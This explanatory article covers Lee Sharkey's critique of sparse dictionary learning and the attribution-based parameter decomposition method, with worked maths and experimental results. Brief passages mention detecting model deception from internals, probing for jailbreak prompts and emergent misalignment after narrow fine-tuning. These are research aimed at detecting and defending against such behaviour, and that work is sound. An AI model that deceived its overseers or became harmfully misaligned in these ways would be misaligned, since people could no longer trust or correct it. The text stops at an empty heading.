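# Lee Sharkey on the limits of sparse dictionary learning and the case for parameter decomposition

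## What is sparse dictionary learning, and what was Sharkey's part in it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually start by splitting a network into pieces that they can study one at a time. By early 2025 their most popular tool for this was sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that represent a network's internal signals as sums of a few patterns from a long learned list. Lee Sharkey helped bring the best-known of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, to language models in 2022, but later came to think that it breaks networks into the wrong parts. In the AXRP podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (3 June 2025), he told the host, Daniel Filan, about an alternative that splits up the network's weights instead of its signals.

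### Parameters, activations and superposition

A neural network performs a long series of fairly simple calculations. Its input, such as a passage of text or a photograph, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by one or more grids of numbers (matrices), applies a nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

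The numbers in the matrices are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed, whether the network processes a picture of a cat or one of the Eiffel Tower. The lists that travel from layer to layer are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey said that the parameters, together with the architecture and the nonlinearities, implement the algorithm that the network has learned, and that the activations are in some sense "along for the ride".

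Each position in a list of activations belongs to one neuron, so a natural way to read a network is to note what each neuron responds to. This occasionally works in image classifiers, where some neurons respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single neuron responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

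*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. Suppose a network represents each feature of its input (a property such as "this is a city name") as a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network can work despite some interference between features, it could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. There would then be too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so most neurons would take part in representing several.

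The group, most of whom worked at Anthropic, showed the effect in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

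Arithmetic on the pentagon shows why it matters so much that most features are absent. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far ones. Subtracting a small constant and then applying a ReLU removes the 0.31 and the negative readings, so the network correctly identifies the active feature. When two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. Superposition is therefore useful when such collisions are rare, which requires that only a few features are active at a time.

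That result is about toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of it carries over to real ones. More than two years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still left open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, every activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. A June 2023 explainer, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, gives the example of a language model that produces the word "prince" because its activation is 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. Researchers don't know the feature directions in advance. Older techniques such as principal component analysis can't find them all, because they find at most as many directions as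 there are dimensions. Sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and statisticians had been using since the 1990s, can find more directions than dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder does the job with a small extra neural network. The researcher runs the language model over a large amount of text, records its activations at one place, and trains the autoencoder to rebuild them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version with two steps. For an activation x, the encoder computes

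c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where each row of the matrix M is a direction and b is a list of learned offsets. The entries of the dictionary are latents, and the list c holds one strength for each of them. (Many researchers prefer "latent" to "feature" here, because "feature" already stands for several different ideas.) A latent is active when x points far enough along its direction, and otherwise the ReLU sets it to zero. The decoder then adds the directions back together, each multiplied by its strength:

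x′ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of M. The list c is usually longer than x. One of the models in the study, Pythia-70M, has activations of 512 numbers, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 latents.

Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x′‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, and α sets its weight. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents for every activation, and none would need to have a particular meaning. Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The rows of M must also have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder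 could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by making every direction longer and every strength smaller.

The penalty has a side effect, which one latent is enough to show. Take an activation of size 2 that lies exactly along the latent's direction, and let α be 0.1. The autoencoder has to choose the strength s that minimises

(2 − s)² + 0.1s

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − s) + 0.1, which is zero at s = 1.95. The expression equals 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975 there, compared with 0.2 at the correct strength, s = 2, which rebuilds the activation perfectly. Training therefore moves s toward the slightly wrong value. In general, the best strength is α/2 below the true one, and in this example a true strength below 0.05 comes out as zero. The penalty that switches off weak latents therefore also makes the autoencoder's values for strong latents too low.

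*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this systematic underestimate shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests for it directly by freezing the choice of active latents, adjusting only their strengths to give the best reconstruction, and checking which way they move. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test on an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, and the adjustment closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest latents and need no penalty, showed no such drift. This suggests that shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty, which is one of several ways to enforce sparsity.

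A transcoder is a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines it as a wide, sparsely active layer that imitates one of a network's layers. It predicts that layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single set of activations.

### Sharkey's part

In December 2022, three months after Elhage and colleagues published their toy models, Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun posted an interim report from Conjecture, an AI safety company where Sharkey was a research engineer. In the report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they proposed using a sparse autoencoder to undo superposition, and tested it first on made-up data, where the right answer was known.

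The three generated twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and mixed a few at a time into artificial activations. To make the data more realistic, they varied how often each direction appeared and made some directions tend to appear together. They then trained an autoencoder on the mixtures alone. To score it, they found the latent closest to each true direction and averaged the similarities.

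The autoencoder recovered the true directions, which slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might well find another set that rebuilt the data just as well. The penalty had to be about right, but anything from roughly 0.03 to 0.3 worked. The size of the dictionary mattered less. Dictionaries with between one and eight times the true number of directions gave almost complete recovery, though larger ones needed larger penalties. Low reconstruction error was not enough to show that the autoencoder had found the true directions, because one with too small a penalty could rebuild the data well using the wrong ones.

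The method worked much less well on a real network, a small six-layer language model. The team had no true directions to compare against, so they relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes matched each other, which they often did not. The team also presented very tentative evidence that a model with activations of 256 numbers might hold more than 100,000 features, and warned that, if so, extracting a large model's features could take more compute than training it. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because he thought many people had read too much into it. He suspected that the language-model autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

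Others soon confirmed the toy result. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Meanwhile, Sharkey and Braun had extended the method to a language model with 16 dimensions. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reproduced their core results on a model with 32 dimensions.

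In work that Sharkey supervised, Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models that other people had trained. They scored each latent automatically. A language model read passages where the latent was active, wrote a description of it, and used the description to predict where else it would be active. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, the latents scored far better than single neurons, random directions or directions from principal component analysis, but their lead shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Scores also varied between latents. A latent for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one supposedly for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero.

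Some latents also affected the model's output in ways that fit what they were active on. One was active on apostrophes, and when the team removed it from the activations, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than the score for any other token. This is better evidence than a good description because it links the latent to the model's behavior. But it came from a handful of latents that the team had searched for.

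A group at Anthropic led by Bricken worked on the same method in parallel and published in the same year. After both papers were out, Sharkey estimated that the interim report had put this line of research between 0.1 and 4 months further ahead than it would have been without it. He expected sparse autoencoders to stay central to the field for the foreseeable future, but he listed several problems with them in the same comment, including shrinkage.

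Sharkey and colleagues recall an initial hope that sparse dictionaries would identify the "fundamental units of computation in neural networks". If the latents were such units, a researcher who understood each of them and how they connect would understand the network. Much of Sharkey's later criticism is about how the contents of the dictionaries fall short of that hope.

Between the interim report and the interview with Filan, Sharkey changed employers twice. After Conjecture he co-founded Apollo Research, which works on detecting deceptive behaviour in advanced AI systems. He was its chief strategy officer, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His team there hoped to detect deception from a model's internals without relying on what the model wrote. In 2025 Apollo decided to concentrate on behavioural tests. Sharkey, Braun and their colleague Lucius Bushnaq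 moved to Goodfire, an interpretability startup. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that he had introduced Goodfire's founders to each other.

He had recently left Apollo when Filan interviewed him. Nearly all of their two-and-a-quarter-hour conversation is about *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a paper by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues that the Apollo team had released in January 2025. The paper introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method for splitting a network's weights into simpler parts that add up to the original weights.

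Sharkey told Filan that the paper grew out of two lines of thinking. His own started from sparse autoencoders, where he and his collaborators kept noticing conceptual problems that eventually became practical ones. The other line was Bushnaq's, which Sharkey describes on AXRP only loosely, as a possible foundation for decomposing neural networks. According to the contributions statement by Braun and colleagues, Sharkey had the idea of splitting the parameters into directions that the network uses only sparsely, and made the first suggestions for how to train for that. Bushnaq, with help from Jake Mendel, worked out a better way to measure which parts the network needs for a given input, and framed the method as finding the shortest description of what the network does. Braun and colleagues also name research on degeneracy as a direct inspiration. Degeneracy means that one can often change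 a network's weights in certain directions without changing its output. This research may be the foundation Sharkey had in mind, though he does not say so.

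## Why did Sharkey conclude that sparse dictionaries fall short?

In his AXRP interview, Sharkey objects that sparse dictionaries describe the results of computations, leave the arrangement of their latents unexplained, handle attention awkwardly and rest on an undefined notion of a "feature". His writing from the same year adds that the dictionaries reconstruct activations too poorly and that their latents change with dictionary size. Those points appear in the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, in the APD paper by Braun and colleagues and, in part, in Sharkey's June 2025 post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. The review combines the views of 29 authors, so some of it may not be Sharkey's own opinion.

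### Results instead of computations

Filan said that APD looked to him almost like a sparse autoencoder for a network's weights. Sharkey agreed that the two had many parallels, but said that APD "focuses more on the computations, rather than the results of the computations". For example, the apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues found doesn't show how the weights detect an apostrophe or turn it into a prediction. According to Sharkey and colleagues, getting from latents to mechanisms takes further analysis that can be laborious, resource-intensive or dependent on the choice of data.

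Sharkey worries about how models will behave in new situations. He told Filan that a model's weights do the generalising, so a researcher who had found, say, its deception mechanisms in the weights could make more robust claims about what it would do elsewhere. Dictionaries also vary with their training text. According to the review, autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had them.

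Transcoders partly address this complaint because they imitate what a layer does. In 2025, Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. used them to trace how latents affect one another, and eventually the output, on particular prompts. In his post, Sharkey calls this "very nice work" and says that such methods can still yield real progress. But on AXRP he groups transcoders with methods that focus mainly on activations. Braun et al. add that sparse dictionary training doesn't require the connections between latents in successive layers to be sparse, so the resulting circuits can be dense and hard to follow.

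Adam Shai, who had replicated Sharkey's 2022 toy result, doubted that the choice between weights and activations was so fundamental. In a comment on the post, he rewrote its argument for parameter decomposition as an argument for "activation decomposition" and found that it read just as well. His version defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations. He added that researchers already test whether representations affect the output. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition keeps most of the existing ideas and is meant primarily to solve the problems they leave unsolved. If so, the case for it depends largely on how serious those problems are.

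### The latents depend on the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it became three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. If latents were the network's basic units, it would be odd for their number to depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

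Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and named a related fault, feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. In a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could identify its first letter. A separate latent for the word "short" supplied that information instead. This latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. If the researchers removed the latent's "starts with S" component beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

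The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate latents, each at strength 1, rebuild it perfectly, with a penalty proportional to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions also rebuilds it perfectly, at strength √2, so the penalty is proportional to about 1.41. With this combined latent active, the "starts with S" latent must stay off for this word, or the autoencoder would count that direction twice.

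Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation on artificial data with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, because the latent may fail to activate in cases that its description seems to cover.

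Leask and colleagues, including Sharkey, tested more directly whether latents could be basic units. They called a set of units canonical if it was unique and complete and its units could not be broken down further. To test completeness, they took eight dictionaries for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and if it got worse, the latent repeated information the dictionary already represented.

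The dictionary with 1,536 latents contained both new latents and new versions of old ones. Of its latents, 657 had no close match in the dictionary with 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). Other latents were mainly new versions of old ones, and some resembled several old latents at once.

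This second group suggested that larger dictionaries combine features as well as splitting them. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary's solution, even though it adds no information.

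To look for such combinations, the team trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 entries and used about four per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size.

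These experiments are good evidence against treating any one dictionary as the correct list of basic units, but weaker evidence about what those units are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, and it is itself a sparse autoencoder whose size the researchers chose. The researchers studied two language models, did not test very large dictionaries, and were unsure whether canonical units exist. They advised choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task.

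On that view, splitting may not be a fault. Chanin and colleagues found one dictionary with separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", and thought this could be more or less useful than a single latent, depending on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge the dispute in their review. Absorption is harder to defend, because the latents no longer mean what they seem to mean. But it may be partly fixable. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in a 2025 post that Matryoshka autoencoders, which change the training loss only modestly, seem to have made substantial progress on both absorption and unwanted combinations.

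### Reconstruction loses too much

A dictionary might have sensible latents and still leave out much of what the network uses. One way to check is to replace a language model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. However, it is hard to decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

Researchers used to score a dictionary by comparing the damage from using its reconstructed activations with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. By this measure, OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from June 2024, argues that the comparison is too generous, because zeroing these activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. It proposes measuring how much pretraining compute a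 language model would need to perform as well as the one with the reconstructed activations. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the original compute.

Sharkey and colleagues rely on this figure in their review. It sounds worse than the change in predictions would, because language models improve slowly as compute grows, so a fairly small drop in performance can correspond to a large cut in compute. Still, the test replaced activations at only one layer, and explaining the whole network would require replacing them at many.

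Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not enough. OpenAI's researchers fitted a formula in which one part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows and another depends only on how many latents can be active at once. With 32 active latents, the second part is about 20% of the error from always predicting the average activation. They suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise, which would make part of the error harmless. However, the review cites evidence that much of the error is predictable from the activations, so dictionaries may be missing real structure. Making dictionaries larger also can't be the whole solution, because a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them.

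### Feature geometry

Filan asked Sharkey how soon APD would explain feature geometry, the meaningful arrangement of latents' directions relative to one another. In their example, the directions for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen are similar, and all three share something German. Sharkey argued that if each latent were a fundamental unit, many of them should not share a hidden variable like this. He suspects that they point in similar directions because a later part of the network applies the same "German computation" to all of them. Likewise, animals might lie close together because the network does animal-related computations on them, and furry animals closer still.

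Sharkey's colleague Jake Mendel had made the underlying argument in 2024, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. As Adam Scherlis put it in a comment on the post, the amount of overlap between two features should have no meaning if features overlap only for lack of room, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, but in practice it has a lot of meaning.

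Mendel's clearest example is the days of the week, whose directions lie on a circle in the right order. If the seven points were evenly spaced, Monday would have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday, −0.22 with Wednesday and −0.90 with Thursday, so days closer together in the week would have more similar directions. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues also arranged features in a pentagon, but those features had no meanings to determine which should be neighbours. Mendel thought that a list of latents and their directions was not an explanation, because the meaningful arrangement is still hidden in a huge table of numbers, much as the network's workings are in its weights.

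On AXRP, Sharkey drew a second lesson from the circle. Describing the days of the week as one two-dimensional object is shorter than describing them as seven directions, and perhaps closer to what the network does with them. Sparse dictionary learning identifies single directions and provides no general way to tell where such an object begins and ends.

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge a possible defence of sparse dictionaries. If understanding a network requires only the relations between a few neighbouring features, researchers may be able to study latents more or less separately and add the geometry where it matters. Sharkey also acknowledged to Filan that a decomposition into simple computations might have an unexplained geometry too, which would "kick the can down the road", though he still expected the decomposition to be an improvement.

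### Attention and the meaning of "feature"

Language models use attention to move information between positions in a text. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and one computation may involve several heads or even layers. Sharkey had worked on decomposing attention with Chris Mathwin, Keith Wynroe and Felix Biggs, all scholars at MATS. He told Filan that they could make some progress by adding "an SAE here or transcoder there", but that it "didn't feel conceptually very satisfying". The experience helped motivate APD. He wanted one method that would work on any network without being adapted to each architecture.

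Partial solutions exist for attention, and some sparse dictionaries cover many layers at once. Sharkey objects that these solutions are inconsistent with one another or don't address the other problems. His objection is as much about elegance as about results. Having several specialised tools is inconvenient, but it would be a serious failing only if they gave incompatible accounts of the same computation.

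The last complaint is about the word "feature" itself. Sharkey told Filan that people had used it intuitively and struggled for a long time to say what it meant. Braun and colleagues go through three definitions and reject them all:

- A feature could be any function of the input. But then "cat or car" would count as a feature just as much as "cat".
- It could be any property that humans can interpret. That leaves out concepts that a network has learned and people have not.
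- It could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That is somewhat circular, because it explains what is in one network by what is in another, and it may not cover objects like the circle of weekdays.

Sharkey came to believe that many of the field's other conceptual problems follow from this one, and he prefers to define features by the mechanisms they activate. Shai thought the looseness was excusable at this stage, and perhaps even useful. The review likewise allows that a confused concept can still be useful in practice.

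### Do the latents help with real tasks?

If imperfect concepts can be useful, it makes sense to test sparse dictionaries on practical problems. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted the results of one such test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training).

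The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property from a model's activations. The team compared ordinary probes with sparse probes, which could use only one or a few latents. They expected the ordinary probes to do at least as well on familiar data, but thought the sparse probes might do better on new data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

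The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to put a dangerous request into capital letters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

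The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new data, contrary to the team's expectation. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. On test data similar to the training set, these scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations, but on new data they scored 0.048 lower with the original autoencoders and 0.039 lower with the improved ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost some information that mattered for the task.

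The latents did help the researchers clean their data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was a latent for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before the main comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for such accidental patterns and for poor-quality data. In a separate post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they reported that probes on latents did not consistently beat simple alternatives under difficult conditions either.

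Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for a while. They based the decision on disappointing results from their own team and several others, though they did not think the method was useless. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that their experiment was not a fair test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because "harmful intent" might not depend on just a few of the model's concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the size of the gap was still evidence against the method, since it had failed to find a concept that people care about.

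Marks's objection is a strong reason not to use this experiment to judge whether latents match a network's real units. It does less to weaken the practical conclusion, because someone who wants to catch harmful prompts has little reason to choose the worse detector. Marks thought sparse autoencoders could be useful as a rough tool, but agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation had reason to be disappointed.

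### A crisis in the field?

Sharkey was one of those with the larger hope. In his post he uses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers work within a shared set of ideas until unsolved problems pile up and cause a crisis. Sharkey divides mechanistic interpretability into "waves". The first, from about 2012 to 2021, looked for meaningful neurons and ran into trouble because so many neurons were polysemantic. The second began in 2022 with superposition and sparse dictionaries. By June 2025 he thought that it was in crisis too, and that the DeepMind post seemed to have been the final trigger.

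He calls this account vague and subjective, and says some researchers felt little need for a new approach. The DeepMind results can't have been his reason for turning to parameter decomposition, because the APD paper came out two months before them. His case was mainly conceptual, whereas Smith and colleagues cared more about whether the tool was useful, and thought a decent approximation might be enough for many purposes.

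Research from 2026 supports both the doubts that sparse dictionaries find a network's basic units and the case for using them as a rough tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. Sharkey's first autoencoders had recovered nearly all the true directions in his 2022 toy data, so success on one artificial dataset evidently doesn't guarantee success on another.

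In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues found a practical use for the geometry that Sharkey considers unexplained. They studied why training a model further on a narrow, harmless task can make it behave harmfully in general. They propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens harmful features that point in similar directions. When they used a sparse autoencoder to find and remove the half of a training set closest to toxic features, harmful behaviour fell by 34.5%, a better result than removing data at random or asking a language model to pick out the bad examples. Such a filter can work even if the latents are incomplete and can be broken down further.

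## How does attribution-based parameter decomposition work?

APD treats all of a network's weights as a single vector. It tries to write this vector as a sum of other vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Each component should carry out one step of the algorithm the network has learned. Braun and colleagues call such a step a mechanism.

The paper's example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may belong to many neurons in several layers, but a single vector can contain them all, with zeros for every other weight. Subtracting this vector from the network's weights, which researchers call ablation, should leave the output unchanged on an input that doesn't use the fact.

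A component can contain parts or multiples of weights, such as half of one weight and minus twice another, as long as the other components make up the difference. Filan found this strange, but Sharkey told him on AXRP that researchers shouldn't assume that mechanisms line up with particular weights or neurons. If they do line up, APD should reveal this.

### Three conditions

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum. APD looks for one in which the components are:

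- faithful, so that they add up to the original weights;
- minimal, so that as few as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input;
- simple, so that each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Any two of these conditions are easy to meet without learning anything about the network. A single component that contains the whole network is faithful and minimal, but not simple. Cutting the weight matrices into arbitrary small pieces gives components that are faithful and simple, but not minimal, because the network would need nearly all of them for nearly every input. A set of newly trained small networks, each specialised in one kind of input, could be minimal and fairly simple but work quite differently from the original.

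A decomposition can meet all three conditions and still reveal nothing about the original network. Suppose that 99 components are specialised networks of this kind, and that the hundredth is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other 99. The total is then correct, and one specialist is enough for each input. To rule out such cases, Braun and colleagues count components as inactive only if turning them down by any amount, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. The fake decomposition fails this test because turning off some of the specialists leaves part of the hundredth component with nothing to cancel it. APD can only approximate the test. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made it a fourth condition, which they call mechanistic faithfulness.

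### The shortest description

The conditions come from minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. In APD, the description covers which components mattered for an input and how much they mattered.

Suppose there are 1,024 components and it takes 8 bits to record how much each one mattered, or 8,192 bits for all of them. If only five mattered, listing just those five takes 90 bits, because each needs 10 bits to identify it (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and 8 bits for its value. Minimising description length therefore favours components that are rarely active.

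The same arithmetic determines how large a component should be. The simplest piece of a weight matrix has rank one, which means it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. Two such pieces that are active on the same input take 36 bits to describe as separate components, but only 26 as one component, because they share an identifying number. If only one of the pieces is needed for an input, the merged component still takes 26 bits, whereas the piece alone would take 18. Merging therefore saves bits overall only when the pieces are usually active together.

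The number of bits per value, α, therefore controls how finely APD divides the network. If α is zero, merging components never adds bits, so the whole network becomes one component. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

In a comment on Apollo Research's post announcing the paper, a reader questioned this derivation, noting that APD calculates one number per component, not one per rank-one piece, so it isn't clear why a higher-rank component should need a longer description. One of the paper's authors replied that the argument technically works, but agreed that this part of the maths was "still kind of unsatisfying". Low rank is a reasonable definition of simplicity, but it doesn't clearly follow from the principle alone.

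### The three losses and a training step

APD starts with random components and adjusts them to reduce three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components:

‖θ* − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C)‖²

Here θ* is the vector of original weights, and P₁ to P_C are the C components. The minimality loss measures how much the output changes when only a few components run:

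D(f(x, θ*), f(x, κ))

Here, f(x, θ*) is the original network's output for the input x, and κ is the sum of the k components that seem to matter most for x. D is a measure of the distance between the two outputs, such as the mean squared difference.

The simplicity loss should penalise rank, which is the number of independent directions that a matrix uses. Rank changes in jumps, however, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. APD relies instead on a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of these directions. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The loss adds up

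|λ₁|ᵖ + |λ₂|ᵖ + |λ₃|ᵖ + …

over all the singular values λ of all the matrices in the active components, with p between 0 and 1. This is a power of a quantity called the Schatten norm. With p = 0.5, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 scores 1, while one with singular values 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1.41. The loss therefore favours concentrating a component's strength in a few directions.

The total loss is the faithfulness loss plus the other two, each multiplied by a weight that the researchers choose. One training step takes four passes through the network:

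1. In the first forward pass, the original network processes a batch of inputs and produces its outputs.
2. The first backward pass calculates gradients, which measure how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. APD uses them to give every component an attribution, an estimate of how much it mattered.
3. In the second forward pass, APD adds up the k components with the highest attributions and runs the network with these weights alone.
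4. The second backward pass adjusts the components to reduce the losses. The active ones get better at reproducing the original output, which should also raise their attributions on similar inputs.

The attribution of a component P in the second step is

A = √(average over all outputs of (g · P)²)

where g is the gradient of one output with respect to all the weights. The product g · P estimates how much that output would change if the whole component disappeared. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out. The calculation needs a separate backward pass for every output number, so "four passes" is a simplification. APD also chooses the k components per input as an average over the batch, which lets some inputs use more than others.

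Matching the outputs may not be enough, because different computations can produce the same outputs. So in some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the second forward pass to reproduce some of the original network's internal activations.

### A test with a known answer

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on the five-feature toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues. Its output is

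ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the strengths of the five features and b is a list of offsets. W is a matrix with two rows and five columns, and its columns are the five directions of the pentagon. Wᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side.

When only the third feature is active, the inputs to the other four columns are zero, so those columns contribute nothing on the way in. On the way out, they produce only small or negative values, which the offsets and the ReLU remove. Setting these four columns to zero therefore leaves the output almost unchanged.

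This makes each column, with zeros in place of the others, a good candidate for a true mechanism. The five resulting matrices each have rank one and add up to W, and an input needs only the matrices for its active features. Standard matrix factorisations couldn't find these five, because they produce no more pieces than the matrix's rank, which here is two.

APD found components that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of W but were shorter. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best match was 0.998, and the matching components were 0.893 times as long as the columns. In a larger version with 40 features and 10 dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 0.935. The components still added up to W, so the missing length must have ended up in other components. This fits the researchers' suspicion that each component had learned small amounts of several mechanisms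 to reproduce interference between features.

The result shows that the losses can recover the true mechanisms, but the researchers needed to know those mechanisms to find settings that worked. Sharkey told Filan that they had searched for values of k that produced them. With poorly chosen settings, APD could miss some features or fail altogether. The five-feature model was especially difficult, and APD worked on it only after the team calculated the attributions from the components instead of the original network.

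### Filan's test cases

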